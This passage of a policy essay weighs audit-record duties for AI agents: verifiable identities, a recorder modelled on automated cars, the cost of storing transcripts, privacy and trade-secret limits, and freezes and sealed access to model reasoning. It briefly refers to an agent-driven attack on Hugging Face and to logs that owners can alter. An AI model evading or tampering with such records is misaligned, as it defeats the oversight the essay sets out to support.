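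Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises organisations to extend identity management to agents so that they can track what each agent does and identify who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities.

An identity that others can verify would have helped in the Hugging Face incident, where any agent could post under any name. Some products already provide one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can check that they came from that agent. Permanent identities are less practical for agents that exist for only a few minutes, so their records could instead name the session and the company that started it.

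Like the algorithm codes in EU trade reports, an identity shows which agent acted but not why.

### The recorder in automated cars

Regulators have already agreed on a short list of events that some automated cars must record. UN Regulation 157 requires cars that can keep their lane and speed without the driver's help to have a data recorder. It records when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when an emergency manoeuvre began and ended, when the car detected a collision, and when the system or the vehicle failed severely.

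Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, for some events, a reason from a fixed list. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in use at the time. Manufacturers have to protect the data against manipulation. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first.

The recorder's main purpose is to show whether the driver or the system was in control. It does not store camera images, so it can't show why a car failed to recognise a pedestrian. But it provides that important information about control at little cost, and regulators did not have to agree on a full explanation of the car's behaviour before requiring it.

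A similar list for agents could include:

- receiving a task or passing one on
- asking for approval, and the answer
- calling a tool that changes something outside the system
- a failed or blocked action, and any retry
- a summary or reset of the agent's context
- a human taking over
- returning a result

Every entry would include the shared identifier, the time and the software versions. Software can detect all of these events, but firms would have to interpret the agent's reasoning to record an event such as "the agent changed its plan". For the loan, the list would show which agent returned €2,400 and whether it had tried anything else first. The reason for choosing the net figure would be missing, like the car's camera images.

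The car recorder is a weaker precedent for linking records across companies. A single manufacturer is responsible for the car's recorder, and an authority approves the type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. No single company can install a recorder in the whole loan chain, so each firm would need its own legal duty to make the entries and pass on the identifier.

### Cheap to store, expensive to read

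Full transcripts take up little space. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so if 1,000 agents each process 5 million tokens, their transcripts total about 20 GB. Storing them for a year would cost about $5 at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month.

A firm would need more space if it saved each agent's whole context afresh at every step. If each agent took 1,000 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens, the total would be 400 GB, most of it repetition. The firm can avoid this by storing each document or message once and recording which ones the model had at each step. Images and large files would add to the total, as would a second log to check the first. Dai and colleagues' second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although they calculated that 1.08 times would have been enough. Even with these additions, storage remains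 a minor expense.

Reading the transcripts is much more expensive. At roughly $300 each, as in the Hugging Face investigation, analysing all 1,000 would cost $300,000. Investigators would therefore study only the transcripts connected with a serious incident, and firms would keep many others that nobody reads.

Well-organised records also take less work to read. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a simulated log for one safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of a dedicated field returned just the correct entry. They designed both the incident and the search, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. A short list of mandatory events could still serve as an index to the transcripts.

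### Objections to keeping more

Transcripts contain a lot of personal data, and the GDPR requires organisations to collect only what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A law requiring firms to keep transcripts would give them a legal basis for doing so, but legislators would still have to show that the duty was proportionate. Proportionality is easier to show for an agent that refuses someone a loan than for one that books restaurant tables.

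Firms can also separate the personal content from the evidence that an event took place. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain of entries remains valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose something similar, but caution that whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data could still identify someone. Fingerprints of short values are a particular risk because anyone could compute the fingerprint of every income from €0 to €10,000 and find the one that matches, unless the firm mixed in a secret random value first.

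Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit who may read a record than to stop firms from making it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event separately, so a firm can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. This protection fails if a court orders the firm to hand over the master key. The researchers leave the model's reasoning out of the record because it may contain secrets or private information, its form varies between models, and a developer's contract may forbid customers to log it. Without the reasoning, an investigator cannot answer one of the five questions.

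A large store of transcripts would also attract thieves, because transcripts can contain passwords, customers' documents and working attack methods, as the log of the Hugging Face attack did. Critics of the Consolidated Audit Trail raised the same objection to its central database. Agent records could avoid a central database if each firm kept its own transcripts, encrypted and without passwords, and shared only identifiers and fingerprints until an investigator asked for more.

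For small firms, the main burden would be adapting their software. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and the core of Dai and colleagues' second log is only about 230 lines of code. But existing systems are harder to change, as Guda and colleagues found when they added a case number to every tool call. Regulators could reduce this burden by requiring makers of agent toolkits and hosting platforms to provide compliant logging by default. Small firms would then depend more on those suppliers, so they would need the right to export their records.

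Private individuals who run agents on their own computers are the hardest case. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that they should instead have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their machines. Zhang's prototype puts a trusted program between the agent and the computer to record every action. The agent can't alter this log, but an owner with full control of the machine can.

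The log would therefore help a person whose own agent had misbehaved, but a victim could not rely on it against a dishonest owner. Forcing people to keep records of what they do at home would also be intrusive and hard to enforce. Businesses that receive the agent's requests could record them instead, and the developer of a hosted model might have the prompts. If the owner runs an open-weight model at home, nobody else has a record of the agent's context or reasoning.

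### Requiring more where more is at stake

These objections argue against requiring every company to keep everything. Regulators could combine several narrower duties.

| Duty | What it would show about the refused loan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief records for every business agent | Who supplied the €2,400, when, and with which version | No sign of how the agent chose the figure |
| Full transcripts for consequential uses | The payslip with both figures, and what the agent did with it | Regulators must decide in advance which uses count |
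| A freeze after a complaint or incident | Everything the firms have not yet deleted | Too late if they delete quickly |
| Sealed access to reasoning held by the developer | Any line in which the agent chose between net and gross | The reasoning may not reflect the real cause |

Brief records are the strongest candidates for universal use, since they are small and contain little personal data. If each of 1,000 agents produced 2,000 events of 512 bytes, the records would total about 1 GB.

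Deciding who must keep full transcripts is harder. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses would cover credit scoring but miss coding assistants and the security tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A better test would also consider what an agent can do, because one that can move money, publish software or change another company's systems can cause serious harm whatever its official purpose.

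A freeze would stop firms from deleting the records of a particular case once someone had complained. The shared identifier would make this practical, because the bank could send the loan's identifier to both outside firms. They would preserve every record containing it and pass the notice on to any company they had used. The notice could then reach a fourth company's agent even if the bank had never heard of it.

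A freeze works only if firms routinely keep transcripts long enough for someone to complain. Six months, the AI Act's minimum for logs, would be a reasonable starting point for transcripts of consequential decisions. The freeze should also cover the exact model version, so that the decision can be replayed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted its research model instead of deleting it, which shows that a company can preserve even a dangerous model without continuing to use it.

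Sealed access could build on the encrypted reasoning that some developers already give their customers. The income-checking firm could store the encrypted text with its transcript, and the developer could decrypt it for an investigator with legal authority. The firm would never see the developer's secrets, and the investigator could use a fingerprint recorded at the time to check whether anyone had later replaced the text. The law would have to make developers keep the decryption keys for as long as their customers had to keep the transcripts.

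Developers could provide sealed access to the model in the same way, and this would do more to establish the cause. At the investigator's request, the developer could replay the income check with and without the word "gross" and return only the figures the model reported. Without seeing the model or its reasoning, the investigator would learn whether the vague request had caused the error. The income-checking firm would have to supply the saved context and scaffolding, and someone independent would have to check that the developer had run the right version.
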